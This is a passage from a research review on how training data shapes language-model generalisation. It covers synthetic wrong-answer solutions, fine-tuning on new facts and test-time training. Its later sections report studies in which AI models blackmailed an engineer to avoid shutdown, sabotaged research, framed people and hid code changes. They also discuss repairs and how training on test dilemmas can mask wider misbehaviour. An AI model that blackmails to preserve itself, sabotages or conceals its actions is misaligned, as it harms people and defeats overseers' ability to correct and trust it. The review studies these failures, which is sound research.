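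One possible reason is that the original teacher's remaining answers still carried the traits after the deletion, while the new answers gave the model a competing example to learn from. Engels and Nanda discuss seven hypotheses but still don't know which features of the data pass the traits on. But a similar pattern appeared in pretraining, where adding stories of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than deleting text about AI. So when filtering fails, the data may still be the cause, and replacing the answers may work.

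### Wrong solutions that teach better than right ones

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested developers' usual assumption that correct training examples are better than incorrect ones. The team had Gemma 2 27B write many step-by-step solutions to each training problem, then sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned smaller models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on human-written solutions, synthetic solutions with right answers, or synthetic solutions with wrong answers.

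The table shows the best accuracy that Gemma 2 2B reached on new problems. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains school problems, and MBPP contains short Python exercises. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human-written solutions.

| Test | Human-written | Human-written, reworded by Gemma 2 27B | Synthetic, wrong answers | Synthetic, right answers |
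|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K | 29% | – | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP | 22% | 28% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | – | – | 16% | 36% |

The 2-point gap on MATH is only ten problems out of 500. The 11-point gap on GSM8K is much harder to attribute to chance, since the test has 1,319 problems, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a gap of 20 points.

Chandra and colleagues give two explanations. Many solutions with a wrong final answer contain mostly sound steps, and synthetic solutions are closer to the text the small model would produce. They estimate closeness from the training loss at the start of fine-tuning, which was 0.86 for human-written MATH solutions and about 0.58 for synthetic ones, whether their final answers were right or wrong.

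Rewording the human solutions tested the second explanation, because the larger model had instructions to keep them correct and add nothing. Accuracy on MATH rose by 3 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and by 7 for a 9-billion-parameter one, which did better with the reworded solutions than with any other set. But the rewording made the text only slightly more predictable (perplexity fell from 4.00 to 3.87), which probably doesn't account for the whole gain. The larger model may also have made the steps easier to follow.

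The final answer was a poor guide to the quality of a solution. The researchers read ten Gemma solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor faults, and four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One problem was to count the ways a student could choose four courses including English and at least one mathematics course. The solution counted the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times each and left out the six with only one, but still reached the correct total of nine.

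In another experiment, the team varied the amount of error while keeping the style nearly constant. They asked Gemma 2 27B for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that had correct answers.

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The starting loss was between 0.55 and 0.59 for every mixture, so closeness to the model's own text can't explain the decline. The model had solved 12% of the problems before fine-tuning, which means the flawed solutions alone made it worse. The decline is steeper than in the earlier experiment with corrupted school mathematics, probably because those solutions had only one fault each.

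Correct training data is reliably better only when other things are equal. When solutions were in the same style, models usually learned more from correct ones, with a 20-point advantage on Countdown. But a small model can learn less from a correct solution in an unfamiliar style than from a partly wrong one in a familiar style, so training examples can be out-of-distribution for the model being trained. The practical repair is to reword good human solutions rather than collect bad ones. The result doesn't extend to false facts, because a statement that gives the wrong capital city has no sound intermediate steps to learn from.

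These models are small. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which was already strong at mathematics, gained little on MATH or GSM8K from any of the data. Chandra and colleagues also left open whether the advantage would remain after reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Correct examples can also do harm when they contain facts the model has never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on question-and-answer pairs and varied the share whose answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than facts consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could previously answer. Stopping the training early limited this increase in errors.

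The usual explanation is that such examples teach the model to guess. When the model has no basis for answering a question, it cannot distinguish a true training answer from an invented one, so it learns to answer questions of that kind confidently.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested a related idea on two early Llama models. They had the 7-billion-parameter model answer trivia questions and built a fine-tuning set from the results, with the correct answer where the model had been right and "I don't know" where it had been wrong. They built another set in the same way from the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model, which knew more. Then they fine-tuned the smaller model on each set and tested it on about 17,500 new questions. These are averages over tests after one to five passes through the data:

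| Source of the fine-tuning answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The larger model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Wrong answers more than doubled with the larger model's set, although neither set contained a false answer. The model attempted about 1,570 more questions, getting 787 more right and 787 more wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two sets are equally good. For medical advice, where a wrong answer may do far more harm, the larger model's set is clearly worse.

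The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new facts. The larger model's set also contained fewer examples of "I don't know", which could have made the small model more likely to answer regardless of which facts were new. A fairer comparison would give both sets the same number of such examples.

Later work suggests that the format of the new facts matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary documents with question-and-answer conversations between a user and the assistant as ways to teach Claude models the contents of Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should think and behave. Both formats contained the same information. Every kind of document tested led to better results on recall and hallucination than its conversational version.

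Their explanation resembles the one for guessing. A model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, so training on more documents fits the way it already learns. A conversation in which the assistant states a fact new to the model may also teach the model that the assistant makes things up. They have not confirmed this mechanism. It would give the pump maker a reason to fine-tune on the new manual itself and not only on sample answers.

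The risk should be small for well-known facts and recent frontier models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had already stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so few of those would be new to them. A company's private documents or last month's events would still be new to these models.

### Worked examples and training at runtime

When a model has the knowledge but the task is unfamiliar, a few solved examples in the prompt can be enough. Given only the question, Gemma 2 2B solved 12% of the MATH problems and Llama 3.1 8B solved 13%. With four solved examples in the prompt, they solved 17% and 19%, the same scores that Chandra and colleagues got by fine-tuning the models on human-written solutions. For either model, the only benefit of that fine-tuning over prompting with examples would have been shorter prompts.

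Examples in the prompt helped less on a harder task. Four examples raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's score on Countdown from 0% to 9%, while fine-tuning on synthetic solutions with correct answers raised it to 34%. Examples also take up space in the prompt, and the model has to process them again with every request. Fine-tuning may therefore be cheaper for a task that users repeat thousands of times a day.

Test-time training lies between the two. It briefly trains the model on the few solved examples that come with a task, then discards the weight changes once the model has answered the question. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) built the training data by hiding one example at a time and having the model predict its answer from the others. On a set of varied reasoning tasks with ten examples each, accuracy rose to 57.8%,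 from 50.5% when the examples were only in the prompt. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to be unlike one another, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 53%, up to six times the accuracy of fine-tuned models without test-time training.

The gain was largest on the puzzles least like the training data, as the mismatch view would predict. The method needs a separate training run for each new task, which delays the first answer and requires access to the weights. It also needs a few correct examples of that task. It can't supply a missing fact, and if someone copied the examples from an outdated manual, the model will learn the outdated answers.

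### Blackmail in a fictional office

Choosing a repair is harder when the aim is to change how a model behaves across many situations. In 2025, Anthropic put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an email agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Several companies' models, including Claude 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. They mainly blame the last.

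There was a runtime mismatch because nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts on its own and uses tools. The pretraining text is also relevant because much science fiction shows AI behaving badly. In a related test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model was playing a character from fiction, since the safety training had shaped the character called Claude.

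The team also tried changing the model's expectations directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI acting in line with the constitution, none written to resemble the tests, and then gave it generic conversational training. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories. In a larger experiment that combined such stories with documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

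These results show that new text can repair the behaviour, but not that old text caused it, because nobody retrained Claude without the science fiction. In the closest experiment, by Tice and colleagues, a much smaller model made fewer misaligned choices after pretraining on data that contained almost no text about AI.

The evidence against the other two explanations is thinner. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the new documents. But they ran that training only on tasks that target harmlessness, so their result is little evidence on whether training for skills such as programming had caused the damage. Researchers at Google DeepMind offer some independent support, having found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) together,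 not from reinforcement learning. They caution against applying this finding to other models.

If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the blackmail belongs in the cell of the two-by-two comparison where a data defect and a distribution mismatch occur together. On their account, the pretraining text did little harm in ordinary conversation, which safety training covered, but in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on expectations learned from that text. Either changing those expectations or extending safety training to the setting could then reduce the blackmail. Whether science fiction about dangerous machines is a defect also depends on the model's use, since a model that helps novelists should know it.

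### Training on the test or on the reasons

The most direct repair was to train the model on dilemmas like those in the tests. The team generated thousands of them, kept the responses in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

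| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant's ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the assistant declining to misbehave barely helped, although the examples closely resembled the test. To generate responses with more ethical reasoning, the team added an instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted it before training. The assistant made the right choice in both sets of examples, but more of its explanation dealt with ethics in the second set.

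In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a user who runs security for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval. The advice data is much less like the blackmail test than the invented dilemmas are, yet it worked as well as a set of those dilemmas 28 times its size. The quality of the responses mattered more than their subject. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

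The two kinds of data differed more on a separate automated audit of many other forms of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A developer who had only the original tests would have rated the two repairs as equal. Worse, a developer who trains on dilemmas like the test can no longer rely on it to reveal wider misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations less like those dilemmas it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. These two models also differ in other ways, so the experiment with matched data is better evidence.

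A change that took less work also helped. The team added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools to conversational safety training, but left the users' requests as they were. Although the tools were never useful for the task, misbehaviour on the tests fell somewhat faster during training, which suggests that part of the original mismatch was merely in how the prompts looked.

### How far alignment training carries

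Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update explains a research team's priorities and is not an experiment, but it draws on a year in which Claude and other systems directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

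The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that training on the test generalised poorly, and they acknowledge that their audits cover a limited set of failures. They also found that, after learning the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Changing one word in the question could still elicit behaviour that the training had not fully altered. After the original blackmail tests had shown substantial progress, researchers at Anthropic found agents in later simulated workplaces altering records and hiding a change to code.

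Other results are more encouraging for failures that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, whereas nobody had thought to test for some of the failures Lindsey describes.

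The documents a model was trained on earlier may determine how its fine-tuning generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values, depending on the documents. The same fine-tuning examples can therefore repair one model well and another poorly, so a developer who reuses a method that worked on another model still has to test it on situations unlike the examples.
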